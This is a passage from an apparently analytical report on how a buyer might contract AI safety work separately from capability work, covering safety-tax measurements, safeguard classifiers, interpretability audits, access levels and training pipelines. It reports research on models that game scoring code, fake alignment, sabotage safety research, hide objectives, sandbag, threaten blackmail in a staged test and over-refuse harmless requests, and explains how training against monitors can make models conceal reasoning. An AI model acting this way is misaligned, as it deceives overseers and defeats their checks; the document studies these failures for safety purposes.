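| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | DirectRefusal | 57.8 | 18.5 |
| | s1.1-7B | DirectRefusal, reworded by the model | 57.8 | 48.7 |
| | s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | 68.4 | 47.0 |
| | s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal, reworded by the model | 68.4 | 60.1 |
| In and colleagues | R1-Distill 7B | DirectRefusal | 72.6 | 55.8 |
| | R1-Distill 32B | DirectRefusal | 76.0 | 75.7 |
| Lee and colleagues | R1-Distill 7B | DirectRefusal | 69.2 | 67.6 |
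| | Qwen3-4B | Self-written examples | 74.5 | 77.2 |
| Fu and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B | SafeChain | 51.7 | 39.1 |
| | Qwen3-0.6B | On-policy self-distillation | 51.7 | 48.0 |
| | Qwen3-8B | SafeChain | 84.0 | 84.3 |
| | Qwen3-8B | On-policy self-distillation | 84.0 | 86.6 |
| Sun and colleagues | R1-Distill 7B | Reinforcement learning with corrected adjustments | 65.5 | 64.8 |

Two of the studies trained the same 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on DirectRefusal, and one found a loss of capability ten times as large as the other. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. The study by In and colleagues included a programming test, on which the score fell from 77.4% to 31.1%. Scores on its three mathematics tests fell by an average of 7 points. Lee and colleagues had no programming test, and they trained only a small set of added weights (an adapter), which tends to disturb a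 model less. A contract that penalised a safety firm for lost capability would have to name the tests, and the penalty could depend heavily on that choice.

Larger models often lose less, but not always. The 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model lost almost nothing from DirectRefusal, whereas s1.1-32B lost 21 points. The source of the training examples doesn't fully explain the losses either. STAR-1, a dataset written with the help of a larger model, was far less predictable to Qwen3-1.7B than the model's own examples, yet training on it left the reasoning average unchanged. All six safety methods that Lee and colleagues compared on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, including DirectRefusal, raised the average.

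STAR-1 follows deliberative alignment, an approach OpenAI introduced in 2024. The model learns to reason about a written safety policy before it answers, so safety training exercises reasoning instead of cutting it short. In tests by In and colleagues, training on STAR-1 raised the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's reasoning average from 76.0% to 79.5% and reduced its rate of harmful answers from 82.5% to 22.6%. The 14-billion-parameter version gained slightly in reasoning, and the versions with 7 and 8 billion lost one or two points. However, s1.1-7B lost 17 points after training on the same dataset, so deliberation doesn't reliably prevent safety training from weakening reasoning.

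Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests, an important drawback that reasoning tests don't measure. After training on DirectRefusal, s1.1-7B refused about half of a test's harmless prompts, which were designed to resemble harmful ones. Adding harmless examples to the training data reduces these refusals. When In and colleagues enlarged their AltTrain dataset from 1,000 to 3,000 examples, wrongful refusals by the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fell from 31.6% to 2.4%, with little effect on reasoning.

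Siddiqui and colleagues conjecture that most of the performance loss attributed to alignment comes from imposing hard limits on what a model may do rather than from teaching it to follow people's intentions. They cite wrongful refusals as evidence, but acknowledge that developers do both kinds of training together, which makes the source of the loss hard to isolate. The measurements above can't settle the question because they cover only refusal training.

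Most published measurements of how much capability this training removes use small open models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Sun and colleagues also trained the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one model and one test. The loss could be smaller in a commercial frontier model, since its developer has more data and can adjust every stage of training. A buyer could ask for direct evidence, such as capability scores for both the released model and a "helpful-only" version like the one Anthropic made of Claude Opus 5.

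### How later training undoes safety training

Training meant to improve capability can also weaken refusals. The reasoning model s1.1-7B was built from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an assistant that had already learned to refuse. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, the reasoning training raised the score on the mathematics problems from 19.2% to 81.4%, but reduced the share of safe responses to one set of harmful requests from 97% to 28%.

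In a study by In and colleagues, seven reasoning models and six ordinary assistants identified harmful requests almost perfectly, but only the reasoning models often complied with such requests. One of them reasoned that a sexist email would be unethical and illegal, then wrote it because the user had asked for it. The researchers attribute this compliance to a pattern of reasoning that the models learn from mathematics and programming, which goes directly from understanding a problem to solving it.

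Their AltTrain examples insert a short assessment of harm between the two steps. Training on 1,000 of them reduced the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's harmful answers from 82.5% to 3.7%, and its average reasoning score rose by two points. Training an 8-billion-parameter model takes about an hour on one graphics card. Xie and colleagues found that ten examples restored most refusals in s1.1-7B, though the model also refused many requests it should have answered. Restoring lost refusals can therefore take little data and compute, but somebody with access to the weights has to check for the loss and retrain the model.

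Safety training can erode earlier safety training. In tests by Fu and colleagues, training Qwen3-8B on the SafeChain safety dataset raised its average rate of harmful answers from 27.3% to 34.0%. SafeChain's examples came from a DeepSeek model, and Qwen3-8B was already fairly safe. A contractor using a standard safety dataset could therefore make a model less safe.

The order of work therefore matters to a buyer with two contractors. If the safety firm finishes first, the laboratory's next round of training may undo its work, much as a few new examples undid what the model had learned from the charter documents in midtraining. If the safety firm goes last, it may lower scores the laboratory has already been paid for. Either way, the buyer would need to test both safety and capability at every handover, and call the safety firm back whenever the laboratory changed the weights.

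### Why the tax is a spillover

The safety tax is a negative spillover because it is an effect of safety training on the model, and it would be just as large if a different firm did the training. It is not evidence that safety and capability are cost substitutes, since cost substitution concerns the contractor's effort. A 20-point fall in a benchmark score, for example, does not show whether the two tasks compete for anyone's time.

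Hiring a second firm therefore wouldn't remove the tax, but it would change the incentives for safety work. Suppose that

measured capability = *t*₁ − τ*t*₂ + noise

where *t*₁ is capability effort, *t*₂ is safety effort and τ is the capability lost for each unit of safety effort. Let a single contractor receive a bonus of 0.5 on each measured result, and let τ be 0.4. An extra unit of safety effort earns it 0.5 for safety but costs it 0.2 in lost capability pay, so it gains only 0.3. A separate safety firm would gain the full 0.5 and would work harder on safety. This is why a negative spillover favoured separate firms in the earlier model of building and operating.

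In that model, the size of the spillover was fixed, but the safety tax depends on the method. Suppose ordinary fine-tuning costs a safety firm 1 and loses 20 capability points, while a gentler method costs 3 and loses 2 points. If each point is worth 0.2 to the buyer, the total cost is 5 for ordinary fine-tuning and 3.4 for the gentler method, so the gentler method is better. A firm paid only for safety would still choose ordinary fine-tuning, but a contractor responsible for both tasks would have a reason to choose the gentler method if its capability bonus were large enough.

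The buyer can give a separate safety firm the same reason to preserve capability by charging it for any capability lost between the checkpoint it receives and the one it returns. The loss is fairly easy to attribute to the safety firm because nobody else changes the weights in between. But the charge also reduces the firm's reward for each unit of safety effort, as the capability bonus does for a single contractor. The buyer therefore has to trade off stronger safety incentives against better protection of capability.

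The gentler methods also tend to need more from the laboratory. Rewording examples or having the model write them requires a copy of the model that can generate text, and the training itself requires the weights. On-policy self-distillation generates new answers throughout training. Sun and colleagues' method uses both safety examples and good reasoning problems in every training step, and their run on the full DeepSeek-R1 used 1,024 AI chips. A safety firm using these methods would be doing much of the laboratory's job.

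### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

A safeguard classifier estimates the probability that a request or an answer breaks a rule. If the probability is above a chosen threshold, the system blocks the text. An input classifier can stop a request before the model starts work. An output classifier can catch a harmful answer to a request that looked innocent, and can interrupt the answer partway through.

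Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a well-known example of filters around a model. The developer first writes a policy describing what the system should block and what similar material it should allow. For chemistry, the policy might forbid instructions for making a weapon but permit ordinary questions about household cleaners. A language model then generates many examples of allowed and forbidden requests and answers, using different languages, styles and disguises. The developer trains the classifier on these examples and tests it against people who try to get past it. When the policy changes, the developer can generate new examples and retrain the classifier without changing the main model.

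Generated examples have to be varied. Siddiqui and colleagues note that developers usually base synthetic data on real material, and that the data can become too uniform if they guide the generator badly. Classifiers also make mistakes. Xie and colleagues used Llama Guard to score answers for safety, and added manual checks because it was known to flag safe ones. In and colleagues combined the votes of several language models to judge whether an answer complied with a harmful request. Compared with human judgements, this method identified 92% of the compliant answers, and 88% of the answers it flagged were compliant.

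When most requests are harmless, even a classifier with a low error rate can block more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a classifier blocks 95% of harmful requests and 0.5% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would block 950 harmful requests and 4,995 harmless ones, so about 84% of the blocked requests would be harmless. A lower threshold for blocking would catch more harmful requests but also block more harmless ones. The buyer should set that balance in the contract, since a firm paid only to stop misuse would choose a very low threshold.

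The amount of computation a classifier adds depends on its size relative to the main model. The computation needed to process a token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters in use. A classifier with 8 billion parameters that reads everything once would add about 2% to the computation of a model that uses 400 billion parameters for every token. Many large models use only some of their parameters at a time. If the main model used 40 billion, the same classifier would add about 20%. Rereading the conversation as it grows would add more.

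### Who could supply the classifiers

Classifiers are probably the easiest safety work to give to a second contractor. They don't make the model more capable, and building them doesn't require changing its weights. The buyer can also easily isolate the contractor's contribution by running the same requests with the classifier on and off. Recognition and refusal seem separate enough for different systems to handle, since In and colleagues found that models recognise harmful requests even when they comply with them. Their test used fairly plain requests, though, and disguised ones are harder to recognise.

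The second firm would still need some help from the laboratory. To train and test an output classifier, it needs examples of harmful answers, and a model that already refuses produces few of them. A helpful-only version of the model would produce more, but sharing it would be dangerous. The firm would also need to retest the classifier whenever a new model wrote in a different style or gained a new ability.

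Responsibility becomes less clear if the laboratory also trains the model to refuse. Suppose the model complies with 10% of harmful requests and the classifier misses 5%. If the failures are unrelated, only 0.5% of harmful requests get through both. If every disguise that fools the classifier also fools the model, 5% do. Each firm could meet its own target while the whole system failed ten times as often as the buyer expected. The buyer would need to test the two defences together as well as separately, including against attackers who adapt to both.

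Classifiers also leave much of alignment unaddressed. They can block only behaviour that their policy describes and that is visible in the text they read. A classifier trained to find weapons instructions won't flag a coding agent that passes its tests by exploiting a fault in the scoring code, because the agent's output looks like ordinary software. Developers can also monitor an agent's reasoning and actions, but a monitor still responds to behaviour that training has already produced. A model with the wrong goal will still act on it whenever the filter misses the behaviour or is absent, as it can be with open-weight models.

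## Interpretability

Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a model, whereas a classifier processes only the text that enters and leaves it. They do this partly in the hope of finding a bad goal before it affects behaviour. This work seems well suited to a separate contractor, because researchers can do much of it on a saved checkpoint without changing the model. Alignment and capability work become harder to separate once someone uses the findings to train the next version.

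### How researchers look inside a model

A language model passes each token of text through a series of layers. The intermediate results at each layer are a long list of numbers called activations. The first step in interpretability work is to run the model on chosen text and record these activations. To obtain them, a firm needs either the model's weights or a laboratory willing to run the model and share the recordings. Collecting activations at full scale takes some engineering. In February 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire published a post about the infrastructure for doing this with a trillion-parameter model.

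The second step is to turn the numbers into something a person can read. A single number rarely has one clear meaning, because the model stores many concepts in overlapping combinations of the same numbers. Researchers therefore look for the combinations, which they call features. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a list of activations *h* as

*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

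Each *d* is a fixed direction that stands for one feature, and each *f* is the strength of that feature at that moment, which is never negative. In its basic form, training minimises

(size of the error in *h*)² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ)

The λ term penalizes the network for activating many features at once, so only a few are active for any token. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the text that activates it most strongly. They need a large sample of text for this, but it doesn't have to be the model's training data.

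Features can form a circuit, in which one leads to another. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives an example in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). When a model reads "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it combines the two names at the word "Jordan" and looks up several facts about him, including basketball and Chicago. At the end of the phrase, it retrieves the relevant one.

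The third step is to test the explanation by changing the activations and watching what the model does. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test with the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude answered 8, but when the researchers replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", it answered 6. If the answer had stayed at 8, the spider pattern might have been only a by-product of a calculation done elsewhere.

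### The Jacobian lens

The spider experiment used a method that Anthropic published in July 2026. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, wanted to find the words that a model is inclined to say at some point, even if it never says them. For each layer ℓ they calculated

*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final,*t′* / ∂*h*_ℓ,*t*

Here *h*_ℓ,*t* is the list of activations at layer ℓ for token *t*, and *h*_final,*t′* is the list at the last layer for the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how much a tiny change in the first would change the second. The researchers averaged over token positions and over 1,000 prompts that resembled pretraining text. To read a set of activations, they multiplied it by *J*_ℓ and then applied the model's usual last step, which gives a score to every token in its vocabulary:

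scores = softmax(*W*_U norm(*J*_ℓ*h*_ℓ))

The words with the highest scores are the ones that these activations generally make more likely. Because the effect is averaged across prompts, a word like "spider" doesn't rank high if a pattern makes it more likely in only one prompt out of 1,000.

Calculating the derivatives requires the model's weights, but not its training data or any further training. Nanda reports that the method seems to work well with only ten short prompts, which makes it practical even for a frontier model. He replicated the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weights model, and would like to use the method when auditing Google's Gemini. Anthropic has released the code, so an outside firm could use the lens on any model whose weights it had.

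The table lists what the common methods need. A single frozen checkpoint is enough for all of them except comparing two checkpoints and searching training data.

| Method | What it produces | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | The features active at each token | Activations from a large sample of text |
| Logit lens | The words an intermediate layer already favours | Activations and the model's output matrix |
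| Jacobian lens | The words an activation makes more likely, now or later | Activations, the weights and a set of prompts |
| Activation oracle | A description of the activations in ordinary language | Activations and a second model trained to describe them |
| Steering and swapping | A change in behaviour | The ability to alter activations while the model runs |
| Comparison of checkpoints | Signs of what fine-tuning taught the model | Activations from before and after fine-tuning |
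| Search of training data | Documents that may explain a behaviour | The training data |

Anthropic used the lens in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one test, the model had to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. As the model typed the false values, the word "manipulation" ranked high in the lens's output. The edit was visible in the transcript, so the lens mainly added evidence that the edit was deliberate.

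Another example makes a stronger case for access to the model's internals. In a staged test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and reads that an executive who is having an affair plans to shut it down. The model never attempted blackmail, so an examiner who could only watch its behaviour would have recorded a perfect result. However, the words "fake" and "fictional" ranked high in its internal activity before it had written anything. When the researchers suppressed the patterns for such words, the model threatened blackmail in some runs.

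Nanda is more cautious about this experiment because suppressing a pattern also makes the model less likely to write the word, and that alone could change what it does next. He still expects some of the effect to be real. He thinks the lens will be useful for suggesting explanations but less so for confirming them, and he expects many false alarms.

### The hidden-objective experiment

Researchers can test such methods by planting a flaw in a model and asking others to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere ran the best-known experiment of this kind. One group trained a model to exploit errors in the reward models used to score it, and to keep this objective secret. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model with different levels of access.

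*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. Its short summary doesn't describe each team's access or identify the team that failed. The result shows that skilled people can find a hidden objective, but a buyer can't tell from the score alone how much less effective a contractor becomes when its access is cut.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* later added evidence on that question. It describes an AI agent that investigated the same model with chat, interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data. The agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, which rose to 42% when the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings. Some of this gain may come from making more attempts, since four independent tries at 13% would produce at least one success about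 43% of the time.

Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and the data search were key to success. A contractor without the weights couldn't use the interpretability tools, and one without the training data couldn't search it, even if the weights were public. But the researchers developed and tested their agents on the same model, so the results may not apply to other models. The agents also failed in ways that people wouldn't, such as losing track of a long investigation.

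### How much internal access adds

Sheshadri and colleagues studied the question with many more models. They trained copies of Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. For each behaviour, they trained some copies on example conversations that displayed it and others on documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which produced 56 models in total. An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any guess was right.

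The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The three best tools did not use activations. The most successful used a helper model to write varied fragments of text for the target to continue outside the usual chat format, which raised the success rate to 58.0%. Having the target write the user's next message raised it to 53.2%, and forcing the opening words of the target's answer raised it to 51.6%.

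Tools that read or changed activations helped with only some of the models. With the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents, but the rate stayed at about 34% on models trained on conversations. With the stronger training, they reduced success by nearly 4 percentage points on both kinds of model. Part of the problem was that a tool meant to make the target more honest often made models admit to faults they didn't have, so the agent wasted time on false leads.

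The agent also failed to use good evidence. One target model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that only passed the tests. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. So a contractor's skill may matter as much as its access. Sheshadri and colleagues used sparse autoencoders that Goodfire had already published for Llama 3.3, which shows that one firm can build such a tool and another can use it.

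These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's earlier finding that interpretability tools were key. A possible explanation is that the 2025 experiment inspired the method of training on documents, and models trained this way were the ones where internal tools helped. Unlike the agents in AuditBench, the earlier agents could also search the training data.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) recommends testing tools that use a model's internals in combination with prompting, because anyone who can read a model's activations can almost certainly also prompt it. By this standard, a contractor with restricted access first loses control over the raw text, since a public chat interface usually doesn't let a user write outside the chat format or choose the first words of an answer. A laboratory could allow both through a private interface without sharing the weights.

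A contractor may still need the weights when a model behaves well because it recognises a test, as Sonnet 4.5 may have done. AuditBench gives little evidence about such models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had a team look for models that concealed their abilities. They found that letting the team train the models helped but didn't make detection reliable.

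Buyers should also trust a clean report less because flaws in the hardest cases are often missed. Suppose a model has an even chance of having a hidden flaw, and the examiner never raises a false alarm. On the easiest models in AuditBench, the best tool found 86.6% of the flaws, so a clean report would reduce the chance of a flaw from 50% to 12%. On the hardest models, the average success rate was 22.2%, so a clean report would reduce the chance only to 44%.

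The buyer could also test the contractor by having someone prepare copies of a model, some with secret flaws and some without, and seeing which ones the contractor identified as flawed. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an in-house test of this kind, in which a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. This test was fairly easy because the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones, because brief fine-tuning tends to leave clear traces. Still, such a test would let the buyer credit the contractor for its own work, which was hardly possible with preference training.

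### The dispute over capability

Researchers disagree about whether interpretability research also makes models more capable. The usual example is the induction head, a circuit that Anthropic researchers studied in 2022. If a text contains the name "Ada Okafor" and later the word "Ada" again, the circuit makes "Okafor" more likely to follow. In 2023, the designers of Hyena, an alternative to the standard transformer, compared possible designs using small recall tasks inspired by this line of research. People who worry about dual use see this as an early sign that understanding networks leads to better ones. They also argue that good explanations change how engineers think, which can improve many later decisions in ways that are hard to trace.

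Sceptics reply that nobody has yet shown a major gain in capability that depended on interpretability. They doubt that Hyena was much of an advance, and they give little weight to papers in which researchers evaluate their own techniques. Engineers can often choose training data well enough through experience and testing, which takes fewer resources than studying a model's internals. Sceptics attribute interpretability's popularity to its well-defined projects and quick results. Some still expect it to help with capability once the methods improve.

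The published record better supports the sceptics. But laboratories rarely publish how they train their best models, and a laboratory that found a valuable use for interpretability would have a reason to keep it secret. Interpretability's known effect on capability is much smaller than that of preference training, so a firm that only examined models would probably have little effect on the other contractor's results. This is less certain for the future, because the evidence from 2026 shows more researchers using interpretability to change training itself.

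Goodfire calls its version of this approach "intentional design". The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, a podcast episode with the company's Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath, introduces it as an addition to the study of finished models. It aims to use interpretability tools to predict what a model would learn from each training example, and then to intervene so that the model learns something else. One simple intervention removes the part of each weight update that would strengthen an unwanted concept. Goodfire warns that this eventually fails if the data still rewards the concept, because the model learns another way to represent it.

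In June 2026, Goodfire published research on predicting and shaping, before training begins, what a model will learn. Such methods would be useful for both alignment and capability work. A developer could use them to stop a model from learning flattery, or to get more mathematical skill from the same data.

Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* discusses the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. It suggests that better interpretability tools might have helped OpenAI trace its testers' doubts to a cause before release. Nobody has shown that current tools could have done this. An outside firm would also have needed the update's data and reward signals, which OpenAI held.

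Gurnee and colleagues also used their findings to train a model. They argued that if a model reasons with patterns for words it might say, changing what it would say should change how it reasons. They therefore trained the model only on the answers it would give if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its conduct, and never on the task itself. The model then behaved dishonestly less often in uninterrupted tasks, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" ranked higher in the lens. When the researchers suppressed the patterns for these words, most of the improvement disappeared.

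Nanda points out that researchers could have arrived at the same training from other theories about language models, so interpretability may not deserve all the credit. The training improved honesty, which is not evidence of a gain in capability. But Gurnee and colleagues describe the technique as general-purpose, and a laboratory could try it with reflections on how to solve a problem well.

### From examining a model to changing it

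Using interpretability in training can also spoil it as a test. If a laboratory rewards a model whenever an interpretability tool finds no sign of deception, the model might become more honest, or it might come to represent deception in a form that the tool can't detect. The forum discussion *Goodfire and training on interpretability* concerns this risk. One participant uses human compassion as a model to defend some designs that connect interpretability to the reward, so the objection may not apply to every system. Reward models have a similar weakness, as Bai and colleagues' experiment with split data showed.

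A buyer has a reason to keep the model's examiner separate from the people who train it, and to reserve at least one examination method that the laboratory doesn't train against. Retraining the model until the examiner finds nothing is a milder form of training against the examiner's methods, because it selects for models that pass the test. The buyer could reduce this risk by having the examiner change its methods between checkpoints and report faults without revealing exactly how it found them.

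Outsiders already do part of this work. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) describe how Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models in simulated situations, with some external safeguards switched off. A contractor with a checkpoint could also examine the model's internals without taking part in training. The contractor would need a new checkpoint after each important round of training, because its features and lenses describe only one set of weights.

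Alignment work cannot be separated from capability work when the buyer wants the fault corrected. The examiner can say that a model edited its score file and that this was probably deliberate. To stop the behaviour, the laboratory might have to repair the scoring code, replace some tasks or change the mix of rewards, and then retrain the model. A model that improves the system instead of falsifying the score is both more honest and better at the job. The examiner could be paid for finding the fault, but testing the new model would not show how much of the improvement came from the finding and how much from the laboratory's repair.

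## What access to the training loop a safety contractor would need

A safety contractor can find a fault by examining a copy of the model, but correcting it usually means changing how the laboratory trains the model. The access the contractor needs therefore depends on whether it only examines the model, trains it further, or helps decide how the laboratory trains it.

### Levels of access

In *Structured access* (2022), Toby Shevlane described how a developer can keep its model and let outsiders use it through an interface that limits what they can do. Much of the later literature concerns what outsiders need beyond sending queries. It usually distinguishes black-box access, which lets a user send inputs and read outputs, from white-box access, which includes the weights and activations. Grey-box access lies in between. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access to materials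 such as training data, source code and logs.

Labels such as "grey-box" and "outside-the-box" access are too vague for a contract. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) counts the ability to fine-tune a model on one's own data as grey-box access, while *Frontier AI Auditing* counts it as outside-the-box. A buyer should therefore list each access right separately.

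| Access | Work it permits | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Testing behaviour, collecting answers for people to compare, building classifiers | Activations, and reliable detection of hidden triggers |
| Fine-tuning through an interface | Training on fixed examples, and testing what the model can do once it stops refusing | Methods that alter each training step |
| Weights | Interpretability, and any training the firm can afford | Finding out when a fault arose |
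| Intermediate checkpoints | Tracing a fault to a stage of training, and working on the model before post-training | Seeing what the training rewarded |
| Scoring code and training environments | Finding loopholes before the model does, and checking what the graders see | Closing the loopholes without the laboratory's agreement |
| A say over the data mix | Adding documents, removing tasks, changing the weights given to different rewards | Little, but the firm now shares control over capability |

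To fine-tune a model through an interface, the contractor uploads examples, the laboratory's servers train the model on them, and the contractor queries the result without holding the weights. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, this gives a more reliable upper limit on a model's dangerous abilities than querying alone. The laboratory would have to switch off any filter on uploaded data, because the examples may be harmful. The interface would be enough for refusal training on a fixed dataset, but not for the method of Sun and colleagues, which corrects every weight update.

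A contractor can use a higher level of access without having every level below it. For example, it could read the scoring code without access to the model, or query an intermediate checkpoint that stays on the laboratory's servers.

More access doesn't always help an examiner. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of the target model the auditors could see, how many queries they could make and how large they were. When the auditors estimated how differently a classifier treated two groups, extra queries and computing power mattered more than access. When they tried to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, they gained most from the first hidden layer they could see, and deeper access added little. Access was decisive when a developer might be cheating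 by reporting the model's response to a different input. A buyer could therefore sometimes offer its examiner more queries instead of access to the model's internals, but only if it trusts the laboratory.

These trade-offs apply to finding faults. Extra queries might help a contractor find a loophole in the scoring code, but they wouldn't let the contractor close it.

In practice, outsiders get much less access than the table describes. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that outside access is often limited to queries and depends on the developer's discretion. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) reports that internal teams have the deepest technical access. Access changed little even after the break-in at Hugging Face. Goyal and colleagues describe an investigation by three outside researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers could address seven questions agreed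 in advance but could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

### How capability training can create misalignment

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 Anthropic paper led by Monte MacDiarmid, provides strong evidence that capability training can do more than make a model more capable. A safety contractor may therefore need access before that training is over.

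The researchers started with a pretrained model and taught it about ways to cheat on programming tasks, in one version by continuing its training on documents that described them. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding environments used to train Claude, choosing ones they knew to be exploitable, and the model learned to cheat. One trick was to end the program early with a code that the scoring software counted as success, so that the tests never ran.

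Nothing in this training rewarded lying to the developers or sabotaging their work, but the model began to do both. When the researchers asked it simple questions about its goals, roughly half of its responses contained reasoning in which it pretended to be aligned. They also had it work as a coding agent on safety research, including the code for the paper itself, and it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time. Scores on the misalignment tests rose sharply when the model learned to cheat.

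When training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave broadly, researchers call it emergent misalignment. A common explanation is that pretraining text associates cheating with other misconduct, so a model rewarded for cheating comes to behave more like a character who would do both.

Ordinary RLHF, with prompts resembling chat conversations, only partly solved the problem. The model then behaved well in chat but remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. Three remedies were effective:

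- The developer can stop the cheating itself, by closing loopholes or penalising attempts to use them.
- It can make the RLHF prompts more varied, so that they cover more than chat.
- It can change the training prompt to say that cheating is acceptable in this task, a method called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but misalignment fell by 75–90%.

Inoculation prompting seems to work because a model that exploits a test after its developers have invited it to do so is following instructions, so the training no longer rewards it for defying them. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) lists the method among the best available defences against emergent misalignment.

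Each remedy requires different access. To close loopholes, a contractor needs the environments and the scoring code. It could provide the more varied RLHF after the laboratory had finished, but if it tested its work only in chat, it would have approved a model that still sabotaged code. Inoculation prompting can take a single sentence, but that sentence has to be in the prompt while the model is learning to cheat, so a contractor who arrived afterwards would have to repeat the training to add it.

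The experiment exaggerates how often this would happen in ordinary training, because the researchers taught the model about the tricks and chose weak environments. But it shows that careless scoring code can damage more than the task it scores. In the model of building and operating, this kind of spillover favoured giving both jobs to one contractor.

Reinforcement learning can also improve alignment. In June 2026, OpenAI researchers trained models on realistic scenarios, rewarding beneficial traits. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training scenarios and under adversarial pressure. A safety firm could write such scenarios, but the laboratory would have to include them in its reinforcement learning, or someone with the weights would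 have to train on them in a separate run.

### What the graders are allowed to see

Some safety properties depend on a detail of the training code. For example, developers monitor a model's written reasoning, called its chain of thought, for signs of cheating. Training against the monitor can make it unreliable, as it can with interpretability tools, because a model penalised for reasoning about cheating may learn to leave the reasoning out and cheat anyway.

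OpenAI published guidelines titled "Towards safety cases for frontier AI training" on 29 September 2026. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Developers should also clean training datasets, penalise attempts to exploit the environments, track whether models recognise tests, and keep records of agents' activity that nobody can alter, under the guidelines. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and almost every item is a change to the laboratory's own pipeline.

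The rule on graders is simple, but both leading laboratories have broken it by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier error had exposed a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's training episodes, and a miscommunication had exposed chains of thought during Opus 4's training.

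OpenAI made a similar mistake with some recent models. It gave Redwood Research a draft of its analysis, which argued that the mistake had not damaged its ability to monitor the models' reasoning. Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly supports that conclusion. An outsider can therefore assess such a lapse from documents if the laboratory notices it and shares the evidence.

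A contractor with only the finished model would have little chance of finding the error. The model's reasoning might look harmless because the model was behaving well or because training had taught it what not to write. Someone who could read the scoring code and the logs could check directly what each grader received. This check would suit an independent firm because it requires no control over the training and produces a clear answer. It would have to run continuously, because a later change to the code could reintroduce the error.

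A contractor would need to be even more closely involved to monitor OpenAI's training runs. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers inspect the model's activations at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the affected activity. A contractor could supply the classifiers, but to operate the system it would need live access to the run and the authority to stop OpenAI's work.

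### Safety work before post-training

A safety contractor might not need access to the reinforcement learning loop if it worked earlier, on the text used in pretraining or midtraining. It could deliver documents for the laboratory to add to the training mix. Results from 2026 studies differ on how well this works.

In a project by the research group Geodesic Research, Tice and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 500 billion tokens of general web text and then 50 billion tokens in midtraining. For one version, they added fictional articles, stories and papers about AI systems that choose the right action in high-stakes situations. These made up about 1% of the text. For another version, they added text about AI systems that choose the wrong action, and for a third they removed most discussion of AI.

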